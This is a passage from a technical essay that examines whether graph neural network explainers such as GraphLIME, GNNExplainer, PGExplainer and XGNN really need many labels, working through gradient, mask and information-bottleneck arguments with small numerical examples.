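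LIME largely avoids both difficulties because it makes its own examples. It could delete "learning" from document 1 and measure how the prediction changes. A document with 18 words needs only 18 coefficients, and the user can make hundreds of altered copies. Toyokuni and Yamada combine this approach with HSIC Lasso to find important nodes or edges. In a test on small artificial graphs, they made each altered copy by removing two nodes at random, and fitted the explanation to 201 graphs, including the original. The number of examples depends on how often the user runs the target model, so the graph can have few nodes and few labels.

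### Missing features

More queries won't help when the features are missing. Chen and colleagues hide the features of unlabelled nodes and, for methods that need features on every node, replace them with the average of the labelled nodes' features. At a labelling ratio of 1%, 99% of the documents then have the same feature vector.

This usually prevents GraphLIME from explaining a prediction. An unlabelled Cora document has about 15 others in its two-hop neighbourhood. If the labels are scattered at random, there is an 86% chance that none of the 15 is labelled. All the documents in the neighbourhood then have identical features, so every feature table is zero after centring and GraphLIME has nothing to select. The predictions may still vary even though the features do not, because documents at the edge of the neighbourhood draw on others further away.

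There is about a 13% chance that exactly one of the 15 documents has a label. Each word then has one value in the labelled document and the average in the others. All words that occur in some but not all of the graph's labelled documents therefore have the same table, so they tie. GraphLIME needs at least two labelled documents to distinguish between words, and only about 1% of neighbourhoods have that many. These percentages are rough, because heavily cited documents have larger neighbourhoods, which are more likely to include labelled documents.

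LIME still runs, but it starts from the average vector, so its list of words describes how the model responds to removing words from an average document. Those words may not occur in the document being explained, which makes LIME's poor scores in Chen and colleagues' tables hard to interpret.

Labelling every document wouldn't solve this problem, because GraphLIME would still fail in the same way if the features of all but 27 documents were hidden. With all the features visible, it would have normal inputs even if only 27 documents had labels. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why few-shot classifiers did badly in their experiments, which is that the missing features prevented the models from relating features to labels.

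### What the tests of GraphLIME covered

Huang and colleagues tested GraphLIME on Cora and Pubmed with two types of graph network. In one test they added ten random features to every node, trained a network to more than 80% test accuracy, and explained 200 of its predictions. GraphLIME rarely listed a random feature, and neither did GNNExplainer, which searches for an important subgraph and important features together. LIME typically listed between one and four random features.

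"GraphLIME: Local Interpretable Model Explanations for Graph Neural Networks" reports another test, in which 30% of the features were marked as untrustworthy, to see whether an explanation would help a simulated user notice predictions that depended on them. With ten features per explanation, GraphLIME's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 92% and 96%. LIME scored between 79% and 91%, and GNNExplainer between 71% and 80%.

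The comparison with GNNExplainer was uneven because the simulated user applied a different rule to it. For GraphLIME and LIME, the user removed the untrustworthy features from a fitted linear model and checked whether its prediction changed. For GNNExplainer, the user rejected the prediction if the explanation contained any untrustworthy feature. Ten randomly chosen features would include at least one untrustworthy feature with probability $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 97%, so the user would reject almost every prediction unless the explainer avoided such features. GraphLIME's lead over LIME is better evidence because the same rule applied to both.

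Huang and colleagues also trained pairs of networks on data with ten random features, and picked the network whose explanations contained fewer of these features. With GraphLIME, this identified the more accurate network more often than with LIME or GNNExplainer, which did only slightly better than guessing. Few-shot learning needs a similar way to choose between networks, but these networks had plenty of labels. An 80% training split gives about 2,166 labelled documents on Cora, 80 times as many as a labelling ratio of 1%.

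With 27 labels, the tests would also need a different scoring rule. The current rule assumes that the model does not rely on the random features, which is reasonable after training on 2,166 documents. A network trained on 27 might rely on one of them by accident, and the rule would then penalize an explainer for correctly listing it.

Agarwal and colleagues approached GraphLIME mathematically. They measure *unfaithfulness* by keeping only the listed features of a node and calculating how far the prediction moves, averaged over the node and slightly altered versions of it. For $m$ nodes in this set, they show that GraphLIME's unfaithfulness is at most

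$$\gamma\,\frac{1+m}{m}\,\big\lVert (1-r) \circ x \big\rVert_2$$

where $x$ is the node's feature vector, $r$ is 1 for listed features and 0 for the others, and $\gamma$ depends on the target model's weights. The product $(1-r)\circ x$ keeps only the features that the explanation leaves out. No label appears in the bound, although labels affect the weights behind $\gamma$. On Cora it is a blunt tool, because the norm only counts how many of the document's words are missing from the list. Omitting a word that the model ignores raises the bound as much as omitting a decisive one.

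Their *instability* bound limits how much a feature's importance can change after slight noise in that feature:

$$\lVert\beta_k' - \beta_k\rVert_F \le \gamma_2 \cdot \mathrm{tr}\Big(\big(\tfrac{1}{e^{\top} W^{-1} e}\big)^{-1} - I\Big)$$

Here $W$ describes the noise, $e$ is a vector of ones, $I$ is the identity matrix, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The constant $\gamma_2$ contains the inverse of the feature's table, but a word's table has no inverse when it covers three or more documents. At least two of any three documents agree on whether the word is present, so their rows in the table are identical, and a matrix with two identical rows has no inverse. The proof also leaves out the sparsity penalty and holds the other features' coefficients fixed, so it can't cover cases where one word replaces another, as "sensor" replaced "robot" above.

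Agarwal and colleagues found no violations of their bounds on a graph of 1,000 bank customers with 27 features and 22,242 edges. Unlike Cora, this graph has few features and many neighbours per node. Their measurements on nine datasets are more informative. On a citation network of 169,343 papers, GraphLIME's unfaithfulness was 0.260, compared with 0.529 for randomly chosen features. On Cora and PubMed, it was 0.001, with a standard error of 0.001, compared with 0.002 for random features. The scores on these two datasets are probably so small because the test hides only the explained document's own words, while the model still receives the words of its neighbours.

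Stability varied more. GraphLIME's instability was 0.052 on Cora, well below the 0.181 for random features, but 0.440 on PubMed, where random features had an instability of 0.180. The target models were accurate (86% on Cora and 94% on PubMed), so poor training doesn't explain the instability on PubMed.

Neither Huang and colleagues nor Agarwal and colleagues varied the number of training labels, the size of the neighbourhood or the share of nodes with features. To test the claim about labels directly, one could keep all the features, train the target model on 2,166, 140 and 27 labelled documents in turn, and record the spread of predictions behind each explanation.

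## Finding the important subgraph with gradients and masks

To find which citations a prediction depends on, explainers usually score every edge and keep the highest-scoring ones. Chen and colleagues claim that gradient methods need many labels because otherwise the gradients vanish. But four common methods (edge saliency, integrated gradients, relevance propagation and GNNExplainer) compute their scores from the target model and don't need true labels.

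The same small example works for all four. A one-layer network predicts whether a document is about genetic algorithms by adding up contributions: 0.5 from the document itself, 3 from a cited document A, 1 from B and −0.5 from C. The total, 4, is the class score, or *logit*. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns it into a probability of 0.98.

### Edge saliency

Suppose every edge has a weight, which is 1 when the edge is intact and 0 when it is missing. The saliency of an edge is the rate at which the class score changes as this weight changes:

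$$S_{ij} = \frac{\partial z_v}{\partial \omega_{ij}}\bigg|_{\omega = 1}$$

Here $z_v$ is the class score of node $v$, and $\omega_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between $i$ and $j$. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition, which treats the adjacency matrix (the table of which nodes are linked) as an input to the model. In the example, $z = 0.5 + 3\omega_A + \omega_B - 0.5\omega_C$, so the saliencies of edges A, B and C are 3, 1 and −0.5.

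One backward pass through the model gives the saliency of every edge. The calculation uses the model's weights, the graph, the node features and a class to explain, normally the one the model predicted.

A derivative measures the effect of weakening an edge slightly, but users usually want to know what would happen without the edge. *Occlusion* measures this directly by deleting one edge at a time and rerunning the model. The two agree in the example because the score is linear in the edge weights, but they can differ in a real network. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) argue in *GNNExplainer* that gradients suit graphs badly, because an edge is either present or absent and a gradient can be very large over only a tiny range of weights. Saliency still seems to work in practice. In earlier comparisons cited by He and colleagues, it was consistently a strong baseline and often beat more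 elaborate methods.

### Integrated gradients

Saliency can be zero for an edge that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, even though $x$ is the only reason the output is 1.

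On a graph, $x$ could be the number of cited documents about genetic algorithms. If a document cites two, both edges have zero saliency. Occlusion also gives each edge zero, because deleting one leaves the output at 1 and only deleting both lowers it to 0.

Integrated gradients starts from a *baseline* input and adds up the gradients on the way from there to the real input. If the baseline is the graph without any edges, the score of an edge is

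$$IG_{ij} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_{ij}}\, d\alpha$$

where $A$ is the adjacency matrix, $F$ is the model's output and $\alpha$ is the strength of all the edges, which rises from 0 to 1. With two citations, $x = 2\alpha$. Each edge has a derivative of 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5 and 0 from then on, so each gets a score of 0.5.

The two scores add up to 1, the difference between the output with both edges and the output with neither. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property *completeness* and show that it holds for practically any neural network. The method approximates the integral with a sum, which takes between 20 and 300 gradient calculations.

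### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides up the output itself. It starts with the class score and works backwards, and at each layer it splits the relevance of a unit among that unit's inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{c_{ij}}{\sum_k c_{kj} + \epsilon}\, R_j$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the contribution of input $i$ to unit $j$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the example, the score of 4 splits into 0.5 for the document itself, 3 for A, 1 for B and −0.5 for C. If the model has constant terms, some relevance goes to them, so the inputs may not account for the whole score.

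The method depends on the model's weights and intermediate values as well as its output. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks can compute the same function with different weights and still get different relevance scores. This matters more with few labels, because 27 labels leave most of a network's weights undetermined. If relevance scores change after retraining, part of the change may come from different weights, even if the old and new models give the same output for every input.

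### GNNExplainer

GNNExplainer looks for a small subgraph $G_S$ that preserves the prediction. Ying and colleagues state the goal as maximising mutual information:

$$\max_{G_S}\; MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $Y$ is the class the model predicts. $H(Y)$ is constant because the model is fixed, so maximising the mutual information means finding the subgraph on which the model is most certain. This does not require true labels, since the label in the objective is the predicted one. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) writes the objective this way and criticises it for using the prediction as its only guide.

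There are far too many subgraphs to try them all. GNNExplainer instead gives each edge a mask value between 0 and 1 and adjusts these values by gradient descent. In the form that most software uses, according to He and colleagues, it minimises

$$-\log p_{\hat{y}}(\Omega) + \alpha \sum_{(i,j)} \omega_{ij} + \beta H(\Omega)$$

- $p_{\hat{y}}(\Omega)$ is the probability of the predicted class when the mask $\Omega$ weakens the edges.
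- $\alpha$ is the weight of the size penalty, which makes every edge costly. Ying and colleagues set it to 0.005.
- $\beta H(\Omega)$ penalises values near 0.5, so that edges end up close to 0 or 1.

GNNExplainer can learn a similar mask for the node features. It uses a true label only if the user chooses to supply one. In a footnote, Ying and colleagues suggest replacing the predicted class with the true one to find out how the model could be made to predict the true class, rather than why it made its original prediction.

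In the example, GNNExplainer keeps A and B and drops C. He et al. prove that for a one-layer linear network, the best subgraph contains exactly the edges with a positive gradient. The size of the gradient hardly matters, so the mask values for A and B both end up near 1.

| Method | What it calculates from | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Gradients on the full graph | 3 | 1 | −0.5 |
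| Integrated gradients | Gradients between the empty and the full graph | 3 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Relevance propagation | Weights and intermediate values | 3 | 1 | −0.5 |
| GNNExplainer | Predictions and gradients on masked graphs | near 1 | near 1 | near 0 |

Real networks are not linear, but GNNExplainer's mask still follows the sign of the gradients fairly closely. He and colleagues compared the mask with a list of the positive-gradient edges for one document in Cora, using a two-layer graph convolutional network. The cosine similarity was 0.957, where 1 means the same pattern.

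### Training gradients and explanation gradients

Training also uses gradients, and the claim about vanishing seems to mix the two kinds. With two classes, the gradient that training uses to adjust a weight $W$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = \sum_{l \in \mathcal{Y}_L} (p_l - y_l)\, \frac{\partial z_l}{\partial W}$$

where $p_l$ is the model's probability for labelled node $l$, and $y_l$ is its label, 1 or 0. The labels matter a great deal here, because each one adds a term to the sum. The gradient also shrinks towards zero once the model fits its labels, which may happen sooner when there are only a few to fit.

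An explanation uses $\partial z_v / \partial \omega_{ij}$, the derivative of one node's score with respect to an edge. This derivative is computed after the model's weights are fixed and involves no sum over labelled nodes. The model in the example could finish training with a training gradient of exactly zero, and its edges would still have saliencies of 3, 1 and −0.5.

"Vanishing gradients" normally refers to a problem in deep networks. Backpropagation multiplies one factor per layer, so the product can become tiny in a network with dozens of layers, but most graph networks have only a few. Gradients can also vanish because an inactive ReLU unit blocks the gradient along every path through it, as He and colleagues mention. A model trained on few labels could conceivably have more inactive units, but this would have to be measured for each model.

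### What Baldassarre and Azizpour tested

For this part of their claim, Chen and colleagues cite a paper that does not study label counts. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Baldassarre and Azizpour, 2019) compares three ways of explaining a graph network: sensitivity analysis, which uses the squared size of the gradient; guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass; and relevance propagation.

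The first task was an artificial epidemic. A sick node infects its neighbours unless they are immune or the link between them is "virtual", and the network predicts who is sick after one step. It trained on 100,000 graphs with up to 30 nodes each, and labels were plentiful because the simulation supplied the correct answer for every node. All three methods found the relevant nodes and edges but weighted them differently. For a healthy person infected by a sick contact, sensitivity analysis gave a lot of weight to the infected person's own state, since being sicker at the start would raise the output. Relevance propagation assigned relevance to the sick contact and the link, which is closer to how people would explain the infection.

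In the second task, the network predicted the solubility of about 1,000 organic molecules. Relevance propagation gave positive scores to OH groups and negative scores to non-polar aromatic rings, which matches what chemists know. Baldassarre and Azizpour did not train either network on a reduced set of labels.

They describe two cases in which gradients fail to reach part of the graph. More labels wouldn't help in either case. In the first, edges have no features, or all have the same ones, so neither gradients nor relevance reach them, although the existence of a link is itself information. They suggest collecting the scores at each step of message passing instead. Differentiating with respect to the adjacency matrix also avoids the problem, because an edge then has a weight even if it has no features. The second case is max pooling, in which a node takes only the largest of its neighbours'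 messages. The gradient then flows back to only one neighbour, so if two sick contacts could each explain an infection, the explanation leaves one out.

Chen and colleagues' main comparison of explainers includes no measurement of gradients in an ordinary network trained on 1% of the labels. They ran all seven of their gradient-based methods, including GNNExplainer, which they put in this group, inside BAED, on a network trained with pseudo-labels for every node.

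### When the probability is close to 1

Gradients do become small when a model is very confident and the explainer differentiates the probability instead of the class score. For a sigmoid output,

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial \omega_{ij}} = p(1-p)\, \frac{\partial z}{\partial \omega_{ij}}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.001 at $p = 0.999$, so the same edge can appear 250 times less important. With two classes, however, the factor is the same for every edge, so the order of the edges doesn't change. In the example, where $p$ is 0.98, the saliencies of 3, 1 and −0.5 become 0.053, 0.018 and −0.009.

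The ranking is lost only when the numbers fall below the computer's precision. In the single-precision format that most neural networks use, a probability rounds to exactly 1 once the class score exceeds about 17, and every edge then gets a gradient of zero. An over-confident model could reach that point whether it was trained on few labels or many.

The obvious remedy is to differentiate the class score, which removes the factor. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, note that some attribution methods already recommend this. It works well with two classes but needs more care with several, because the probability of a class also depends on the scores of its rivals:

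$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial \omega} = p_t \sum_{i \neq t} p_i \left( \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial \omega} - \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial \omega} \right)$$

Suppose one edge raises the score of every class by 1, and another raises only the predicted class's score, by 0.5. Ranking edges by the predicted class's score alone would put the first edge on top, although it has no effect on the probabilities. Differentiating the log-odds, $\log\big(p_t/(1-p_t)\big)$, gives the same ranking as differentiating the probability, and the gradients don't shrink as $p_t$ approaches 1, provided the software calculates the log-odds directly from the class scores.

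Class scores can also level off, as they do in the two-citation example because of a ReLU inside the network. Integrated gradients handles that case, but its attributions can come largely from a part of the path where the score hardly changes. Miglani and colleagues split the path from the baseline to the input at the point where the class score had made 90% of its total rise. In Inception-v3, an image classifier, the attributions from the second part were about 2.5 times as large on average as those from the first, contrary to the common intuition that the first part dominates. The individual gradients in the second part were still sizeable but largely cancelled out.

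Those late gradients were also less informative. When Miglani and colleagues removed pixels in order of importance, attributions from the first part of the path scored 0.284 for faithfulness, compared with 0.249 for the whole path and 0.157 for the second part. They found the same order in two other image classifiers. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also treats saturation along the path as a problem for the method. A two-layer graph network may behave differently from a deep image classifier, which is easy to check by plotting the score along the path. The path also includes graphs with half-strength edges, which the target model was normally not trained on.

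### Gradients of a loss

Some explainers differentiate a loss instead of an output. A loss compares the model's probability with a target, so this is the one place where a gradient explanation might need a label. It also creates a different way for gradients to vanish. With two classes and a target $b$, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \omega_{ij}} = (p - b)\, \frac{\partial z}{\partial \omega_{ij}}$$

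which is zero for every edge if the model's probability equals the target. The table compares the factors that multiply an edge's saliency, ignoring their sign:

| Model's probability | Class score | Probability | Loss, target 1 | Loss, target 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.099 |

Using a target of 1 for the predicted class does little harm, because the loss is then $-\log p$ and its gradient ranks the edges by size in the same order as the gradient of the probability $p$. Ying and colleagues used a loss gradient as a baseline for GNNExplainer. GNNExplainer beat the alternatives by 17.1% on average at finding planted patterns in artificial graphs, but the models being explained had labels for 80% of the data, so the result is little evidence about few-shot models.

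A soft target, which gives a probability for each class, is riskier. Chen and colleagues describe BAED's edge scores as the gradient of the output, but their formula takes the gradient of the loss between the network's output and a soft pseudo-label. If their software follows the formula, the scores shrink as the network fits its pseudo-labels better, and a perfect fit would make them useless for ranking edges.

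With three or more classes, the ranking can change well before that. Suppose the network gives probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the pseudo-label is 0.70, 0.21 and 0.09. The factors for the three class scores are then 0, −0.01 and 0.01. An edge that affects only the predicted class's score gets no importance, and the ranking depends only on a small error in the other two classes.

### When the output hardly depends on the graph

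The vanishing-gradient claim is most plausible for a model that has learned almost nothing from its edges. Suppose A, B and C contribute 0.002, 0.001 and −0.001, and the document itself contributes nothing, so the probability is 0.5005. The gradients are tiny, but not because of saturation, since $p(1-p)$ is at its maximum of 0.25. Switching to the class score or to integrated gradients still gives A only 0.002.

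Saliency would still rank A first every time on this model, but the ranking would mean very little. The differences are so small that retraining with another random seed could easily reverse them. No edge matters much, so presenting A as the reason for the prediction would be misleading.

Some of the models Chen and colleagues tested may have been like this. On DBLP, a citation network, four standard graph networks all had an accuracy of exactly 0.443, which is what would happen if each of them put every document in the same class. The missing features are a likely cause, since filling them in with an average can give a whole neighbourhood identical features, the same problem that stopped GraphLIME. GraphSAGE, one of the four networks, can average a node's vector with those of its neighbours. If those vectors are identical, deleting an edge does not change their average.

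In that setting, an edge's gradient is zero if the software recalculates the average as edge weights change. If it keeps dividing by the original number of neighbours, all edges in a one-layer network have the same gradient. Neither result gives a useful ranking. Gradients can therefore vanish in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but labelling the remaining nodes would not restore them unless those nodes' features were also added.

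GNNExplainer responds differently to a saturated model and a flat one. Leaving the entropy term aside, an edge's mask value rises only if

$$(1 - p)\, \frac{\partial z}{\partial \omega_{ij}} > \alpha$$

At $p = 0.999$, an edge with a saliency of 2 gives 0.002 on the left side, which is below 0.005, so its mask value starts to fall. The probability falls with it until the two sides balance at $p = 0.9975$, so the optimisation leaves the saturated region without help. In the flat model, edge A gives only 0.001, and weakening it barely changes $p$, so its mask value keeps falling. The same happens to the other edges, which leaves the mask empty.

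He and colleagues observed this effect for individual edges. They trained a network to decide whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours in graphs of 2,000 mostly grey nodes. The edges to grey neighbours had gradients close to zero, and the size penalty drove their mask values towards zero.

They had switched the entropy term off for that test, and with it on, chance can play a part. On a completely flat output, the slope of the objective for each edge is

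$$\alpha - \frac{\beta}{|E|} \log \frac{\omega_{ij}}{1 - \omega_{ij}}$$

where $|E|$ is the number of edges. Mask values start at random around 0.5. With 20 edges, $\alpha = 0.005$ and $\beta = 1$, an edge that happens to start above about 0.525 has a negative slope and drifts up towards 1, although the model doesn't use it. How often this happens depends on how widely the software spreads the starting values.

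An empty mask would be a clear warning, but users may never see one, because Ying and colleagues lower the threshold until the explanation reaches a chosen size (ten on their real datasets). Even a flat model therefore gets an explanation of the usual size. Running GNNExplainer again with another seed may reveal the problem, because the selected edges will probably change.

A more direct check is to delete all the edges and measure how much the class score changes. The score falls from 4 to 0.5 in the original example and from 0.002 to 0 in the flat model. Integrated gradients gives this difference automatically, because its edge scores add up to it exactly.

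## Explainers that must themselves be trained

Some explainers have their own weights and must be trained before they can explain anything. Chen and colleagues are referring to these explainers when they claim that generating a subgraph takes many labelled examples. But a training example doesn't need a human label if the target model can supply the answer, as it does for PGExplainer and XGNN, two of the best-known trained explainers.

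### PGExplainer

GNNExplainer fits a new mask for every prediction. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduces PGExplainer, which trains one small network to score edges across many predictions. This network can then score the edges of a new graph without further training.

To score the edge between $i$ and $j$, the network takes the target model's final vectors for both nodes. In node classification it also takes the vector of the node being explained, $v$, because the same edge can matter for one node and not for another:

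$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}([z_i; z_j; z_v])$$

Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the target model on the whole graph and record its class probabilities.
2. Score every edge.
3. Turn each score into a random edge weight between 0 and 1, $\sigma\big((\log\epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij})/\tau\big)$. Here $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and a smaller $\tau$ pushes the weights closer to 0 or 1. Edges with high scores usually get weights near 1.
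4. Run the target model on the reweighted graph, and adjust the scoring network so that the new probabilities come closer to the original ones.

The loss is

$$-\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{c} P\big(c \mid G^{(i)}\big)\, \log P\big(c \mid \hat{G}^{(i,k)}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of training instances, $\hat{G}^{(i,k)}$ is the $k$-th random version of graph $G^{(i)}$, and $c$ runs over the classes. Luo and colleagues add the same two kinds of penalty as GNNExplainer, on size and on weights near 0.5.

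Both probabilities in the loss come from the target model. The published pseudocode lists true labels among its inputs but never uses them.

In the earlier example of a document about genetic algorithms, citation A raised the class score by 3 and citation C lowered it by 0.5. The loss is 0.093 if the random version keeps only A and 0.693 if it keeps only C, so training raises the score of edges like A. These numbers would be the same if the document were really about something else.

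PGExplainer can train on unlabelled examples. On Cora with 27 labels, it could train on all 2,708 documents, as long as their features are visible. If the features are missing and every node in a neighbourhood ends up with the same vector, PGExplainer gives every edge in that neighbourhood the same score.

A shortage of labels can still harm the explainer's training through the target model. For the flat model described earlier, whose probability was 0.5005 with all its edges and 0.5 with none, the loss is about 0.693 whichever edges remain, so the scoring network learns almost nothing except to satisfy the penalties.

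### How many graphs a shared explainer needs

Luo and colleagues trained PGExplainer on 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 30 instances. They measured how reliably it ranked the edges of a known pattern, such as a house-shaped group of five nodes, above the other edges. The scores rose and varied less with more instances, but were already fairly good with only a few.

This is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The target models had trained on 80% of the data, and most of the patterns were planted and recurred in nearly identical form. Half of the instances left over after choosing the training set formed a validation set for tuning PGExplainer's settings, which wouldn't be possible for someone with only five graphs in total.

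Labels can be scarce even when graphs are plentiful. Many molecules have no laboratory results, and a bank has its transaction network even if nobody has investigated the accounts. A shared explainer is more likely to run short of training graphs when the graphs themselves are rare or private. Fitting a separate mask to each prediction avoids this problem because it needs only the graph being explained.

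### XGNN

XGNN doesn't explain a particular prediction. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *XGNN*, ask which graph the target model would assign most confidently to a chosen class $c$:

$$G^* = \arg\max_G P\big(f(G) = c\big)$$

They use reinforcement learning to train a generator that builds such a graph one edge at a time. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to the rewards it receives.

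- The *state* is the graph built so far. For molecules, it can start as a single carbon atom.
- The *action* is to add an edge. It starts at a node already in the graph and ends either at another such node or at a new one from a list of allowed types. For the mutagenicity dataset MUTAG, the list has seven elements.
- The *policy* is the generator itself, a graph neural network that gives a probability to each possible starting node, and then to each possible end node given that start.
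- The *reward* combines the target model's class probability with a check of validity rules.

The reward for step $t$ is

$$R_t = \Big(p_c(G_{t+1}) - \frac{1}{\ell}\Big) + \frac{\lambda_1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \Big(p_c(G^{\text{final}}_j) - \frac{1}{\ell}\Big) + \lambda_2 R_{\text{rules}}$$

where $p_c$ is the target model's probability for class $c$ and $\ell$ is the number of classes. The first term is positive if the new graph scores better than an even split between the classes. An edge may also pay off only later, so XGNN finishes the graph $m$ times from that point and averages the results in the second term. The last term is negative if the new graph breaks a rule.

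Suppose there are two classes, the new graph has a probability of 0.70, and ten finished versions average 0.85. With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and no broken rules, the reward is $0.20 + 0.35 = 0.55$. The generator's loss is minus the reward times the log-probability of the chosen action, so training makes this action more likely. If the reward is negative, XGNN makes the action less likely and removes the edge.

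XGNN doesn't require a labelled graph, or any graph from the dataset. It needs the trained model, the list of node types, a size limit and the rules. Instead of using examples, it queries the target model, 11 times per step in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. Chen and colleagues' claim is therefore wrong about XGNN, the one generator they cite. However, XGNN explains graph classification, so it wouldn't directly apply to the node classification tasks in which they count their labels.

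### Strange graphs with high scores

Yuan and colleagues first tested XGNN on a model that separated graphs with cycles from graphs without them. The graphs XGNN generated for the "cyclic" class always contained a cycle, and those for the other class never did. On MUTAG, the graphs it generated for the "mutagenic" class often contained carbon rings and NO2 groups, which is consistent with the chemistry of mutagenicity.

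The results for chlorine were less consistent. It appeared in many of the "non-mutagenic" graphs, which suggested that the model treated it as a sign of safety. But when Yuan and colleagues started from different atoms, XGNN also built graphs with chlorine that the model classified as mutagenic. They took this as evidence of a flaw in the model and suggested paying more attention to chlorine compounds in training. The target model's 96.3% accuracy was measured on its training data, so its accuracy on new molecules could have been lower.

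Fewer labels would probably make meaningless graphs with high scores more common. Training constrains the model on graphs like the labelled ones, but a generator can produce graphs unlike them. If one in 1,000 meaningless graphs scores above 0.95, a random search through 5,000 of them has a 99% chance of finding at least one. XGNN moves towards graphs that score well, so it should find one sooner than a random search would.

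A strange graph that the model scores highly does reveal something about the model, but it may reveal little about how the model classifies real molecules. One can test this by looking for the same pattern in unlabelled molecules and measuring how far the class probability falls when the pattern is deleted. If the pattern rarely occurs in real molecules, it can't be the reason for many of the model's predictions about them.

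Someone has to write the validity rules that are supposed to keep the generator's graphs realistic. For MUTAG, Yuan and colleagues limited the graph's size, allowed only one edge per pair of atoms and capped each atom's bonds at its chemical valency. They warn that the results may still not be real compounds. In *PAGE*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2022) object that XGNN often fails to give reliable explanations unless someone designs the reward precisely for each dataset. Writing a rule takes expertise, as labelling does, but one valency rule covers every molecule. It is hard to think of an equally simple rule for realistic transaction networks in fraud detection.

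PAGE finds a typical pattern in existing graphs instead of generating one. It groups graphs of a class by the vectors the target model gives them, picks three near the centre of each group, and searches for a subgraph they share. In one test, Shin and colleagues gave a simplified version only ten graphs, though the target model had trained on the full set. This version recovered a complete house pattern in four of five trials, and a carbon ring in all five trials on a benzene dataset. It missed the pattern with two houses because ten graphs were too few to group. So a method that needs real graphs can work with very few of them if the target model is good.

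Shin and colleagues also trained target models with 0% to 50% of the labels corrupted, and checked whether more accurate models gave the explanations higher probabilities. For PAGE, the rank correlation was positive on all six datasets. For XGNN, it was negative on three, at −0.40, −0.31 and −0.16. Shin and colleagues suggest that a good model gives XGNN's graph a low score when the graph lacks part of the true pattern. The negative values are weak evidence because each correlation used only 11 models, one per corruption level. With that few models, two unrelated quantities would give a correlation of −0.40 or lower about one time in ten.

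### Explanations that only signal the class

An explainer could highlight a carbon–carbon bond in every molecule that the model classifies as mutagenic and a carbon–hydrogen bond in all the others. Anyone who knew this code could infer the prediction from the highlighted bond, even though the bond did not affect the prediction.

Huang, Shirani and Luo (2024), in *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, prove that a widely used objective allows this. The *graph information bottleneck* looks for a subgraph $G'$ that minimises

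$$I(G, G') - \alpha\, I(G', Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term favours explanations that keep little of the graph $G$, and the second favours those that identify the class $Y$. The theorem covers every task in which the graph fully determines the label, along with some others. For any positive $\alpha$, it shows that at least one of the best explanations depends on the graph only through its class.

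For example, suppose half of the molecules are mutagenic, and each of these contains one of four equally common groups. An explainer that works as intended returns that group, or a fixed bond if the molecule is harmless. Its explanation always reveals the class (1 bit) and, for the mutagenic half, also reveals which group is present (2 more bits), for an average of 2 bits. The code with two bonds reveals only the class, or 1 bit. Both identify the class perfectly, but the code conveys less information, so it scores better on the objective.

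The remedy is to run the target model on the explanation:

$$I(G, G') + \alpha\, CE\big(Y, f(G')\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the model's prediction for $G'$ agrees with $Y$. A lone carbon–carbon bond now scores well only if the target model classifies it as mutagenic. Huang, Shirani and Luo note that GNNExplainer and PGExplainer already compare predictions in this way, although earlier papers had justified the comparison as an approximation.

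Their formula uses the true label for $Y$, whereas PGExplainer uses the target model's prediction. The prediction is the better choice when labels are scarce, because it is available for every graph. It is also what the explainer is meant to explain.

The remedy depends on how the model classifies small fragments. A model trained on ten whole molecules has had no training on isolated bonds, and may classify one as mutagenic for no good reason. PGExplainer could then use something like the code, because the node vectors it receives already carry information about the class. Applying the deletion test described earlier to the highlighted bond in the full molecule would help to detect this.

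The same paper describes another weakness, which more training graphs wouldn't remove. PGExplainer scores an edge using only its surroundings, out to as many steps as the target model has layers. If a molecule contains an NO2 group and an NH2 group far apart, and either is enough for the prediction, the scores for edges in one group can't take account of the other group. The paper argues that such explainers can't pick out the patterns accurately when there are several.

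### Training an explainer before the task is known

Few-shot learning often involves many small tasks, and training a separate explainer for each would take a lot of computation. *Task-Agnostic Graph Explanations* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduces TAGE, which needs only one explainer for all the tasks. TAGE is for models built in two stages. A graph network first learns to turn graphs into vectors, and a small classifier, the only part that needs labels, then learns each task from those vectors.

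TAGE trains its explainer on the first stage alone:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_p\Big[ MI\big(p \otimes \mathcal{E}(G),\; p \otimes \mathcal{E}(T_\theta(p, G))\big) \Big]$$

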